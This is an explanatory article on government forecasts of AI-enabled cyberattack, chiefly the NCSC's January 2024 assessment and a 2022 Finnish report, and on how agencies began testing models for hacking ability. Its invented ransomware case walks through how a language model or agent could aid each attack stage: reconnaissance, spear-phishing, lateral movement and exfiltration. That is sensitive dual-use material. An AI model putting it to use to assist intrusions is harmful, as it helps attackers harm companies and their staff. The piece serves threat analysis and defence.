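# Early government threat assessments of AI-enabled cyberattack, and how security agencies came to test AI models for hacking ability

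## The agencies, the stages of a cyberattack and the three questions about AI

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, an attacker breaks into computer systems or disrupts them, using artificial intelligence to do part of the work or speed it up. Such attacks became a pressing concern for governments after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with a browser could use, including criminals. ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It can therefore answer questions, draft emails, translate and write computer code.

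On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted political leaders, AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety. On 24 January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a forecast of how AI would affect cyberattacks over the following two years. Governments then moved from writing forecasts to testing AI models for hacking ability. The main agencies involved are the NCSC and two American ones, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They serve different clients and have access to different secret information, and only some of them have an interest in carrying out attacks.

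### Whom the agencies serve and what they see

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which intercepts communications. The government created the centre in 2016 from parts of GCHQ and of MI5, the domestic security service. Its clients are businesses, public bodies and private individuals. According to its website, it writes guidance for them and helps contain the damage when an attack succeeds. The NCSC says it based its January 2024 forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on classified intelligence, which most of these clients never see, as well as industry knowledge, academic work and open sources.

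The NCSC works on defence, but its parent agency, GCHQ, also takes part in attacks through the National Cyber Force. The British government set up this unit in 2020 with staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the foreign intelligence service SIS and a defence laboratory. Its commander reports to both a general and the director of GCHQ. According to the National Cyber Force's *About us* page, the unit's daily operations include disrupting terrorist groups and countering hostile states' disinformation, while the NCSC builds up the country's resistance to attack.

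GCHQ's two interests conflict whenever its researchers find a flaw in widely used software. Telling the manufacturer gets the flaw fixed for everyone, while keeping it secret lets British spies go on using it, along with anyone else who finds it. A flaw with no fix yet is called a zero-day. GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) acknowledged in a joint statement that they do not disclose every flaw they find, and published the procedure they use to decide, called the Equities Process. The test is whether keeping the flaw secret brings "a clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process* by IPCO, the office of the commissioner who oversees the procedure. An AI model good at finding such flaws would interest both sides of GCHQ.

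The NSA combines the two roles under one name. It intercepts foreign communications and breaks foreign codes, and it also makes the codes that protect American weapons and military communications. It is part of the Department of War. The NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* page describes a third activity: the agency "enables computer network operations", the official term for hacking and related work. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that one general, Joshua Rudd, heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which has the military's own hackers, and that the two share a campus at Fort Meade in Maryland. The NSA also has an elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, which dates from the 1990s and which the agency recently revived. Matishak's anonymous sources said that the agency was reorganising itself around five centres, including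 one for cybersecurity and one for AI.

On the protective side, the NSA's first clients are the owners of "national security systems", though it also serves companies that make weapons. The legal definition of these systems includes those used for intelligence or for codes related to national security, and those whose contents must stay classified for defence or foreign policy reasons. NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces the definition in its *national security system* glossary entry. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* of June 2026, which replaced a 1990 directive, the NSA's director is the "National Manager" for these systems. The director can send emergency orders to the heads of other agencies, examine their secret systems for weaknesses that a foreign service could exploit, and run a technical centre that certifies security. Few organisations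 know as much about both carrying out break-ins and preventing them.

CISA is a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security and has had its present name since November 2018. Jen Easterly, its director when ChatGPT was released, told Congress in *CISA 2025* (Easterly, 2023) that CISA leads the defence of the civilian federal government's networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity, telecommunications and banking. Much of that infrastructure is privately owned, and under the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* section, CISA gives its owners technical help "upon request". The section lists only protective duties and gives CISA no power to spy or attack. CISA does see secrets, mostly ones that others have collected. Under the law, the department is entitled to receive intelligence from other agencies,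 CISA's analysts must hold security clearances, and the NSA and the CIA may lend CISA staff.

CISA is also much weaker than when it wrote its AI plans. It had 3,732 full-time employees in 2025, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and has lost around 1,000 since the start of the second Trump administration. *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by August 2026 lawmakers wanted Congress's watchdog to find out which abilities CISA had lost along with those employees.

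### Classification and clearance

Governments classify information by the harm its release would do. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the most sensitive intelligence is further divided into compartments, each open only to people approved for that subject. The British levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. A security clearance is official permission, given after vetting, to see material up to a certain level. Even someone with clearance needs a work-related reason to see particular material.

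Secrecy rules cover computers as well as people. NSPM-12 requires the committee that governs national security systems to make its guidance available separately on Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret systems, because officials cannot simply copy a file from a higher system to a lower one. An agency cannot type secrets into a chatbot that runs on a company's ordinary servers, and the company's engineers cannot read a secret report about how spies use their product unless they hold clearances. When the NCSC publishes a judgement that rests partly on classified intelligence, outsiders can check the reasoning but not all of the evidence.

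### A ransomware attack, stage by stage

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Security specialists describe a ransomware attack as an attack chain, a series of stages from researching the target to taking data out. In the following invented case, a small criminal group abroad attacks Brackwell Freight, a haulage company with 300 employees. The case shows the stages and how a language model could help the attackers at each one.

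The group begins with reconnaissance, which the NCSC defines as researching a target to find possible ways in. Brackwell's website names its managers, its job advertisements mention the software it runs, and an accounts clerk has described her duties on a professional networking site. A person could collect all this in an afternoon. A language model would mostly increase the scale of the work, because it could read and summarise the same pages in minutes, even if they were in a language the criminals do not speak, and then do the same for five hundred other companies.

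Next the group needs access. It sends the clerk an email that appears to come from a customer, with a link to a fake login page. This is spear-phishing, a targeted message meant to trick one person into an action such as giving up a password. Clumsy translation and spelling mistakes have long helped people spot such messages, but the NCSC noted that AI could already write them without those mistakes. A model can also answer convincingly if the clerk writes back with a question. If she had been too careful to fall for the email, the group might have looked for a device that Brackwell had failed to update. AI could shorten that search, which matters because the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on devices without it was already shrinking before 2024.

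The group can get in with the clerk's password, but it needs tools to stay in and do damage. These tools are malware, which is malicious software, and exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. Many criminals rent them from other criminals. A model can help a beginner use rented tools by explaining, correcting and adapting code. Finding a new flaw and writing a reliable exploit for it is much harder, and a model that could do this would change what the group could attempt.

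The clerk's computer holds little of value, so the attackers move from machine to machine (lateral movement) towards administrators' accounts and the company's backups. Each network is different, and a wrong step may set off an alarm. A chatbot can advise the attacker by interpreting what they see and suggesting what to try. A model set up as an agent, with software that lets it run commands and read the results, could take the steps itself. This difference matters when testing models, because a chatbot's usefulness as an adviser depends on the skill of the person asking.

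Before locking Brackwell's files, the group copies them to its own computers, a step called exfiltration. The stolen data often includes many thousands of documents, more than anyone has time to read. A model can sort them and pick out the contracts, medical notes or bank details that would embarrass the company most. Finally, the group encrypts the files, which makes them unreadable without a key, and demands payment for the key and for its silence. A model could draft the demand, negotiate in good English and estimate from the stolen accounts how much Brackwell can afford. The NCSC's table of stages ends at exfiltration, so it contains no judgement on this last step.

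AI that helps with one stage of an attack does not necessarily help a group complete it. If a group uses AI to write perfect emails but nobody in it can find a way through a network, it steals more passwords but does not collect more ransoms. It can, however, sell those passwords to a group with the missing skill. Help at an early stage may therefore increase the number of completed attacks, even when the group that used AI could not have completed one itself.

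Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with AI and what the same attacker could do without it. An attacker without AI would still have search engines, rented tools and helpful accomplices, so a model that repeats a freely available manual adds little. Uplift also depends on the attacker's starting point. Suppose a novice's emails deceive one recipient in 400 without a model's help and one in 100 with it, while an expert's rate rises from one in 20 to one in 16. The novice has gained far more in proportion, but the expert is still more dangerous. For this reason the NCSC graded uplift separately for three classes of attacker, and added "from low base" to some of its grades for the least skilled.

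### Three questions under one name

Brackwell's case concerns AI as a tool for attackers. Officials writing about AI and cyber security in 2023 and 2024 often addressed one of two other questions, or discussed all three together.

One question is how to protect AI systems from attack. If Brackwell ran a customer-service chatbot, an intruder might corrupt its training data, trick it into revealing customers' addresses or steal the model outright. The intruder could do all of this without using AI. Gen. Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, had such dangers in mind when he announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that Nakasone described AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" and from theft by foreigners. The NCSC's *Guidelines for Secure AI System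 Development*, published the same month as the Bletchley summit, also address this question.

The other question is how much AI can help defenders. Brackwell's mail filter might have used a model to recognise the false customer. The NCSC expected AI to help defenders detect attacks and sort urgent alarms from trivial ones, and CISA has run a pilot project that used AI to look for flaws in government software.

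CISA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence covered all three questions. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed the plan's aims as promoting AI for defence, protecting AI systems from attack and deterring malicious use of AI against infrastructure. Combining them is reasonable for an agency organising its own work, but it can mislead a reader who wants to know whether AI makes attacks worse, since most of a document on "AI security" may be about something else. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment was narrower. It left out threats to AI tools, and on defence it said only that AI would offset part of the added threat and that nobody yet knew how much.

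The questions overlap in places. Anyone who steals a model from its developer gets a tool without the developer's safeguards, so poor protection of AI systems can leave attackers better equipped. Finding a flaw also takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to exploit it. A test showing that a model is good at finding flaws is therefore as relevant to defence as to attack, but it cannot show which side will gain more.

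### Judging attackers and measuring models

The January 2024 forecast was a threat assessment, a judgement about attackers. Analysts ask who intends to attack, what skills and money they have, what they are already doing and what they will probably do next. The evidence comes from intercepted communications, investigations of past break-ins and informants in industry. Analysts express their conclusions as probabilities because they are predicting the behaviour of people who hide what they do.

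A capability test measures what a model can do under particular conditions, with particular tools and a set amount of time. Testers might build a small imitation of Brackwell's network in a sealed laboratory, give the model a goal and count how many of the stages it completes. Or they might give it a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds. They can repeat the test on next month's model and compare the scores. The results may differ in a real attack, because a real company has staff who may notice it, and a real attacker may be better or worse than the testers at using the model.

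Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A model may pass every test while criminals ignore it because their old methods still make money, and a model that fails at hacking can be very useful to a fraudster who only wants well-written letters. But every assessment relies on some assumption about what models can do, and tests can check that assumption. The NCSC stated its assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the two years, and warned that such a breakthrough could affect the development of malware and zero-day exploits.

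The two activities also require different kinds of access. An intelligence agency can judge attackers from sources it already has, but to test a model that a company has not released, it needs the company to hand the model over or open a connection to it. By the summer of 2026, the NSA was seeking access to all AI models under a government testing programme that companies join voluntarily, its deputy director said (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He did not say which companies had joined.

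## The UK National Cyber Security Centre's assessment of January 2024

In January 2024 the NCSC forecast that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging over the following two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. The short document includes a policy comment that covers the Bletchley summit, with an emphasis on what AI can do for defenders. The centre's own analysts wrote the rest, including eight key judgements.

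The analysts did not say which of their judgements rest on classified intelligence and which on industry or public sources. The published text has no footnotes and names no attack, hacking group or AI model. Fourteen months later, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025) published common standards under which British intelligence analysts should keep a fully referenced version of each assessment for auditors. If the analysts already worked that way in 2024, a referenced version of this assessment exists inside the government.

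The missing evidence matters most for statements about the present. For example, the analysts stated as fact that every type of attacker was "already using AI, to varying degrees", and readers have to take this on trust. Outsiders could find some support for the claim in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Mercer and Watson, 2024), a briefing paper for the Alan Turing Institute. It described a Microsoft report on five known hacking groups, all of which had used language models to write or improve scripts. Five groups are too few to show that hacktivists and small-time criminals were doing the same.

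### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts tie phrases such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability so that readers understand them as intended. Ministry of Defence analysts developed the scale in the early 2000s, according to Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* (2023), and the whole assessment community now uses an updated form. The ranges below come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the examples come from the January 2024 assessment.

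| Phrase | Probability | Example from the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Only attackers with expertise, money and good data will manage the more sophisticated uses |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Easier access to victims' systems will add to ransomware |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Highly capable states hold enough malware to train a model on |
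| Unlikely | about 25–35% | The more advanced uses will appear before 2025 |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | None |
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | None |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate. Defence Intelligence explained that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy.

The NCSC wrote that the more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance, in this case that attackers would achieve those uses before 2025. The analysts could equally have written that attackers would "likely" not achieve them before then. Many people would take "unlikely" in its everyday sense to mean a smaller chance, and so feel safer than the assessment justified.

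The "unlikely" judgement covers only the period to the end of 2024, a little over eleven months from publication, while the assessment as a whole covers two years. If the chance had stayed the same from month to month, 25% to 35% over eleven months would have grown to between about 46% and 60% over two years, or more if models improved. The judgement therefore offered little reassurance to a company planning its defences to the end of 2025. The analysts also used "before 2025", "to 2025", "over the next eighteen months" and "over the next two years" without explaining how these time limits fit together. "To 2025" could mean the start of that year or the end of it.

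Analysts normally report their confidence as well as a probability. PHIA has them rate it as high, moderate or low, according to how good their information is, how rigorously they examined it and how quickly the subject is changing. Two estimates can have the same probability but different confidence. Someone might put both a coin toss and a football match between two unknown teams at 50%, but one good report about the teams could change the estimate for the match, while nothing is likely to change the one for the coin. The January 2024 assessment gives no confidence ratings, which would have been useful to readers because companies were releasing better models every few months.

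### Three classes of attacker and five activities

In the assessment's central table, analysts graded how much AI would help three classes of attacker over two years. The first class is highly capable states, which have strong skills in both AI and hacking and plenty of resources. The second is other capable states, companies that sell hacking tools and services to states, and organised crime groups. The third is less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. The number after each grade below is its place on the NCSC's key, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). "No uplift" is not in the key and is marked 0 here.

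| Attackers | Reconnaissance | Phishing, other social engineering, passwords | Tools (malware, exploits) | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift (2) | Uplift (3) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift (1) | Uplift (3) |
| Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Moderate uplift (2) | Uplift (3) | Minimal uplift (1) | Minimal uplift (1) | Uplift (3) |
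| Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift (3) | Significant uplift, from low base (4) | Moderate uplift, from low base (2) | No uplift (0) | Uplift (3) |

The scale oddly ranks plain "uplift" above "moderate uplift". Most people would take the bare word to mean an unspecified improvement, and "moderate uplift" to be at least as much. Someone who missed the key, in small print below the table, could conclude that AI would help states more than novices with reconnaissance, when the analysts meant that it would help novices more.

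For highly capable states making malware and exploits, the analysts wrote "realistic possibility of uplift", which is a probability, whereas every other cell gives a size. On the yardstick, the phrase means a chance of 40% to just under 50%, but "uplift" could mean either any improvement or the third grade on the key, a substantial gain. On the first reading, the analysts thought it slightly more likely than not that these states would gain nothing from AI in making tools, while ordinary criminal gangs would gain a little. The second reading fits the rest of the assessment better, since the analysts also described highly capable states as the best placed to use AI for advanced malware.

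The text of the assessment also doesn't always match the key. In paragraph 8, the analysts expected capable states and most companies selling to states to gain "moderate capability uplift" in social engineering, reconnaissance and exfiltration. In the table, the same group has a moderate grade only for reconnaissance and a full "uplift" for the other two. This might be because paragraph 8 covers eighteen months and the table two years, but more probably the analysts used "moderate" in its ordinary sense and forgot that it was also a grade. Either way, the grades are too imprecise to use in calculations, though their broad pattern is fairly clear. The analysts expected AI to help most with finding victims, deceiving them and handling their stolen data, and least with moving through their networks.

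### Volume, phishing and ransomware

The judgement that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks is the most confident in the assessment and the hardest to get wrong. The analysts put the chance of an increase at 95% or more but did not estimate its size, so even a very small increase would make them right. They also did not explain how to separate AI's contribution from other causes. In paragraph 11 they wrote that more frequent, complex and damaging attacks "will indicate" that attackers have learned to use AI effectively.

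Attacks were already increasing, however. *British intelligence warns AI will cause surge in ransomware volume and impact*, an article on the cyber security news site The Record, cited data from Britain's data protection regulator showing 874 ransomware attacks on British organisations in the first three quarters of 2023, against 739 in the whole of 2022. At that pace 2023 would have ended with about 1,165, a rise of 58%. Muncaster (2024), in *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning*, cited an analysis of cryptocurrency payments that put ransoms for the year at a record $1 billion or more. Somebody who knew nothing about AI could have predicted more attacks from these trends. Under PHIA's later standards, events should be able to contradict a judgement, but almost nothing except a fall in attacks would have contradicted this one.

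The NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing something or giving something away. AI could already hold a convincing conversation with a victim and produce documents to use as bait, and the analysts thought it highly likely that this would increase. They wrote that by 2025 everyone would find it difficult to judge whether an email or a password reset request was genuine, however much they knew about security. They gave no probability for this claim. It matters in practice because many companies train their staff to spot phishing by its clumsy writing. Jason Nurse, a researcher at the security company CybSafe and the University of Kent, suggested to Muncaster two other checks, which better writing does not help an attacker pass: whether the recipient was expecting the message, and whether it came from the sender's usual address.

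A large gain in skill may also produce a smaller gain in harm. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that the damage from a new capability depends on who adopts it and what they want, as well as on how good it is. For phishing, it concludes that models' skill at writing messages may change the overall threat less than measurements of that skill suggest. The table's "significant uplift" for novices is a rating of skill, so it cannot be read directly as a forecast of how many more people will lose money.

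The analysts thought it highly likely that AI would make network managers' work harder, because attackers' reconnaissance would become quicker and more precise at finding devices without the latest security updates. A manager who used to have weeks to install an update would have less time, even if attackers developed no new techniques.

The ransomware judgement follows from the judgements on phishing and reconnaissance. AI makes it easier for novices to get into accounts and gather information, and ransomware gangs get much of their access through phishing, so better phishing should lead to more ransomware attacks. The analysts called AI's contribution to ransomware "likely", meaning a probability of 55% to 75%, well below their near-certainty about its effect on cyberattacks in general. The caution is reasonable, since a gang with a stolen password still has to get through the network and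 make the victim pay.

Other sources support the emphasis on access. The NCSC's press release, *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, noted that most ransomware incidents come from criminals exploiting poor basic security, not from sophisticated techniques. Mercer and Watson cited the security company CrowdStrike's figure that 75% of the intrusions detected in 2023 involved no malware, partly because stealing or buying logins worked so well. Even if AI did not improve malware within two years, it could still help attackers with the methods used in most intrusions.

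The National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime in Britain, added its own analysis to the press release. It found that criminals had begun to develop their own AI models and rent them out. It also thought it unlikely that any other form of cybercrime would replace ransomware in 2024, because ransomware was a profitable, established business.

### Stolen data and training data

Exfiltration is the only activity for which the analysts gave all three classes of attacker the same grade. They attributed this to how quickly a model can sort stolen material. A foreign intelligence service could use one to search a ministry's emails for the few that mention a negotiation, and the gang that robbed Brackwell Freight could use one to pick out embarrassing contracts. Neither needs to be good at hacking to benefit from this sorting, which may be why the grade doesn't vary with skill.

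The NCSC also expected attackers to train AI on stolen data and use the improved AI to steal more. This data would almost certainly make later operations faster and more precise. Pavel Goldman-Kalaydin of the identity-checking company Sumsub told Muncaster that such data might include personal details, financial records, intellectual property and raw computer logs. A gang could use a company's emails to imitate its managers, and its logs to learn what normal activity looks like. But ordinary business data contains very little about how to write malware. The cycle is therefore plausible for phishing and reconnaissance but much weaker for tools, although the NCSC described data as the main barrier for all three.

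The analysts thought a model might generate malware that current security filters would miss, but only if somebody trained it on "quality exploit data", meaning good examples of working attack code. They saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had large enough collections of it. Mercer and Watson explained that others did not because public collections contain mostly common and simple malware. Sharing the dangerous kind raises legal and ethical problems, and the best exploits, which can sell for up to $7 million each, are too valuable to give away. Criminal models such as WormGPT were trained on material from the dark web, but the most reliable and stealthy techniques were not there either.

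This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mercer and Watson cited paragraph 6 of the NCSC's assessment for their statement that only states, platform owners and security companies have access to the most sophisticated malware. That paragraph mentions only states, and puts the chance that their collections are adequate at less than even. Mercer and Watson's own reason for doubting AI-written malware is that good malware has to balance stealth, security and function, and the models of 2024 could not plan well enough to do this. They also observed no noticeable increase in detections of new malware since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. This evidence is useful but limited, because malware that evades detection is not counted.

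The argument from data also assumes that attackers must train their own models. In paragraph 9, the analysts noted that public models had largely removed this need for simple operations such as spear-phishing. If a company's general-purpose model became good at writing exploits through its ordinary training in programming, a criminal would not need a collection of malware, only access to the model and a way around its safeguards.

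### Who gains better malware?

Paragraph 6 and the table appear to disagree about malware and exploits. In paragraph 6, the NCSC wrote that AI would probably make existing techniques more efficient, but that the work would still depend on human experts. Any limited uplift would therefore "highly likely be restricted to existing threat actors that are already capable". In the table, novices get moderate uplift in tools, the highest definite grade, although paragraph 6 seems to exclude them. Organised criminals and capable states, who already have the skills, get only minimal uplift, and highly capable states get a realistic possibility of uplift.

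The analysts added "from low base" to the novices' grade, which explains part of the puzzle. A novice who starts with almost no skill can improve far more than an organised gang and still be far behind it, so "moderate uplift (from low base)" and "minimal uplift" can both be fair descriptions. But paragraph 6 is about who gets any uplift at all, and a low starting point can't explain how novices gain anything if uplift is restricted to capable attackers.

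Novices might buy AI-enabled tools that they cannot make themselves. The analysts thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell such tools to anyone willing to pay, and they noted in the table that the middle category of attackers would spread them to novices. On this reading, paragraph 6 describes the people who develop malware, and the table also includes the people who use it. But if AI barely improves the gangs' own toolmaking, it is not obvious what improved tools they have to sell. They might sell tools that are easier to use but no more powerful, such as ones with a chatbot to guide the customer.

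Mercer and Watson similarly described a language model as a teacher and assistant that makes it easier for a beginner to start writing malicious software, though the quality of the result depends on the user's expertise. The most sensible way to combine the two passages is probably that novices get more out of existing tools, while new and difficult tools remain limited to experts. The NCSC did not say this, and the difference between the passages matters to a company like Brackwell Freight. Someone who read only paragraph 6 would expect the company's usual attackers to have no better malware in 2025 than in 2023, while someone who read only the table would expect a moderate improvement.

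Paragraph 6 also covers lateral movement and agrees with the table, which lists minimal uplift for capable attackers and none for novices. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) later reported that expert estimates for this stage varied widely. One argument for low uplift was that AI would not let attackers do more than skilled people already could. Others pointed out that lateral movement involves hours of trial and error, which a capable enough model could automate, and that this might help weaker attackers more than strong ones. On the related step of gaining higher privileges on a machine, sceptics argued that success depended mostly on the victim's defences. Others replied that most small and medium-sized companies have terrible defences, which an attacker with AI could exploit more fully. "No uplift" for novices was therefore one of the table's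 bolder entries, and it depended on AI remaining an adviser that needs a competent person to act on its advice.

### The assumption of no breakthrough and the offset from defence

All these judgements depend on the NCSC's assumption of no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the two years. The NCSC stated this assumption openly, which was good practice. PHIA's later standards encourage analysts to identify the assumptions behind a judgement and to understand what follows if those assumptions are wrong.

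The glossary describes transformative AI as an advanced system "with transformative impact on society", and gives as an example a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. That threshold is very high, and nobody could use it to decide whether the assumption still held. Malware development would change long before AI reached it. If a model wrote exploits as well as a good professional but did nothing remarkable in medicine, law or physics, the assumption would technically still hold, but paragraph 6 would be wrong. Steady improvement in programming was a more immediate risk to the forecast than a breakthrough, and the analysts did not discuss how much improvement they had allowed for.

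The assessment also gives no probability for a breakthrough, so readers have to make their own adjustment. The judgement that sophisticated uses would "highly likely" stay with well-resourced experts can be put at 85%, the middle of the range for that term. A reader who sees a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough, and thinks sophisticated uses would then spread widely, would multiply 85% by 80% and get 68%, which is only "likely". The same adjustment would barely weaken the warning that attacks would increase, because a breakthrough would probably increase them further. The reassuring parts of the assessment therefore depend much more on the assumption of no breakthrough than the alarming parts do.

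The analysts expected better detection and safer design to offset AI's impact on the threat, but they did not say how likely or how large the offset would be, and it is unclear whether their forecast of more attacks already accounts for it. Suppose criminals send a million phishing emails and filters miss 2% of them, so that 20,000 arrive. With AI the criminals send 1.5 million, but better filters miss only 1%, so that 15,000 arrive. "Volume" in the assessment could mean either the number of emails sent, which rose by half, or the number that arrived, which fell by a quarter.

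The balance between attack and defence could also change over time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) sketches a possible sequence in which dependable AI defenders first strengthen systems enough to frustrate AI attackers, expert AI attackers then regain the advantage, and superhuman defenders finally build systems that even superhuman attackers struggle to break. This sequence is speculative, but it suggests that any single figure for how far AI-enabled defence offsets AI-enabled attack would soon be out of date. In January 2024 the NCSC expected such an offset, but no published measurement supported it. The agency later returned to the subject with UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three ways in which AI could help defenders: making systems harder to break into, detecting and investigating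 threats, and automating the response.

### How the press and specialists received it

The NCSC's own press release, published the same day as the assessment, was the first account to state its findings with more certainty than the analysts had. The analysts wrote that better access "will likely contribute" to ransomware, but the press office changed this to "will contribute". It also inserted "including ransomware" into the judgement that attacks would almost certainly increase, which raised the stated probability for ransomware from 55–75% to at least 95%.

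The Record followed the press release, reporting that British intelligence was "almost certain" of an increase in ransomware and calling this the highest "confidence rating" that its analysts use. The phrase is the highest step on the probability scale, and confidence is a separate rating that the analysts did not publish. Rappler, a Philippine news site, kept the word "likely" for ransomware. It also reported, in line with the table, that opportunistic hackers without advanced skills would improve the most.

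Press reports changed the sentence about states' malware collections even more. The analysts had put the chance that highly capable states possessed enough malware to train a model effectively at just under half. A state with such a collection would still have to train the model, get it to work and produce malware that evades real filters. TNW's *States could already produce AI malware that evades cybersecurity defences, experts warn* (2024) skipped these steps in its headline, although the article quoted the original sentence and described a "realistic possibility" as slightly less than an even chance. Tech Monitor went further, reporting that several states "are probably in possession of" AI-generated malware able to escape sophisticated antivirus software. On the yardstick, "probably" means a chance of more than half, and the analysts had not written that anyone possessed such malware.

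In the NCSC's press release, Lindy Cameron, then head of the centre, called the use of AI in cyberattacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" and said she did not expect it to transform the risks in the near term. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *NCSC 2023 Annual Review* (2024), the centre had similarly concluded in its previous yearly review that AI was more likely in the short term to amplify existing threats than to create wholly new ones.

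Muncaster welcomed the assessment because companies that sell security products dominate discussion of AI threats, which makes it hard to tell real dangers from hype. The experts in the article mostly accepted the NCSC's conclusions, though Nurse thought that deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of a person's voice or appearance, were a more pressing problem than malware that adapts to its victim. Goldman-Kalaydin's company, Sumsub, had recorded ten times as many deepfakes in 2023 as in the year before. Kevin Reed, the security chief of Acronis, pointed out that protective software had used AI for more than a decade to spot unusual behaviour, and he expected more contests of AI against AI. Sumsub and Acronis both sell defences against the threats their staff described, so their agreement is not fully independent support for the assessment.

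The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded the press coverage in its monitor of harm from AI. OECD's *UK NCSC warns AI-enabled ransomware surge* (2024) classifies the story as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because the articles described possible harm and not an actual attack, though few of the headlines made this clear.

By the end of the year, the British government was describing the predicted increase in attacks as already under way. In its *Annual Review 2024* (2024), the NCSC wrote that many states and criminals "are already using" AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. In January it had reported the use of AI as fact but the increase only as a prediction. The review's passage on AI cites no case or count to explain the change. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, wrote in a foreword that AI "is also transforming the cyber threat", which Cameron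 had denied in January. The NCSC published a follow-up assessment in May 2025 that looks ahead to 2027.

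## Other government assessments of 2023 and 2024

A Finnish agency published a forecast of AI-enabled cyberattack thirteen months before the NCSC did. The British government also covered the subject before the NCSC's forecast, in a broader paper in October 2023. American, German and Canadian assessments followed during 2024. Most of them agreed with the NCSC that AI made deception easier and helped beginners, but they differed over malware, ransomware and how close AI was to attacking without human help.

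### The Finnish report of December 2022

Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, published its report on 13 December 2022, less than two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers at the Finnish security company WithSecure wrote it, and Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency paid for it, according to that agency's *Artificial intelligence will shape future cyberattacks*.

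Aksela, Marchal and colleagues based *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2022) on public research and reported frauds. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that divides an attack into 14 tactics, or goals, such as getting in, staying in and moving between machines. They asked which tactics AI could help with, through abilities such as automation, stealth and social engineering. They concluded that AI mostly helped at the beginning and end of an attack, and did little for running malicious code, keeping a foothold or gaining higher privileges. The NCSC's later table also showed the smallest gains in the middle of an attack, but the Finnish researchers thought automation would help with moving between machines, where the NCSC expected little or no uplift.

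Aksela and colleagues put together an imaginary attack from tools anyone could already obtain, to show how far existing technology could go. One program wrote personalised phishing messages, another searched for software flaws, planning software chose a route through the network, and a content-recognition model picked out the files worth stealing. The example shows that tools existed for most stages of an attack, but not that they would work together against a real company. WithSecure's *AI security innovations needed to keep pace with cyber attacks* (2022) described real attacks using AI as very rare and confined to social engineering.

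The best evidence in the report also concerns social engineering. In 2019 criminals used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to obtain $243,000, and in 2020 others imitated a bank director in Hong Kong to order transfers of $35 million. SNAP_R, the phishing program in the imaginary attack, had also outperformed people in a live experiment. It wrote tweets four times as fast, and more recipients clicked on its links.

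Aksela and colleagues thought that probably only advanced attackers, such as states, were using AI in 2022, and that less skilled attackers would adopt it over the next five years as the tools became cheaper and easier to find. Adoption was faster than they predicted. Beginners had just gained access to ChatGPT, a free tool that required no AI expertise, and in January 2024 the NCSC wrote that attackers of every type were already using AI.

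The warning is also stronger in the English summary than in the Finnish one. In the English summary, AI-enabled attacks are a threat that "organisations are unable to cope with". In the Finnish summary, only "many" organisations cannot cope, and AI is not yet likely to create entirely new kinds of attack, a point the English summary omits. The difference matters because the report influenced policy. Computer Weekly's *Finish government to bolster spending on cyber AI defences* reported that the new government's security plans would closely follow the report's findings, so a company that sells cyber defences had helped make the case for public spending on them.

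### The British paper of October 2023

The UK Government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, carries a notice that it is not official policy. One of its annexes, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, reads much more like an intelligence assessment and ends with the probability yardstick. The annex draws on intelligence assessments, research, experts and open sources, but does not identify the source of each judgement. It covers risks ranging from disinformation to chemical weapons, so it has only a few paragraphs on cyberattack.

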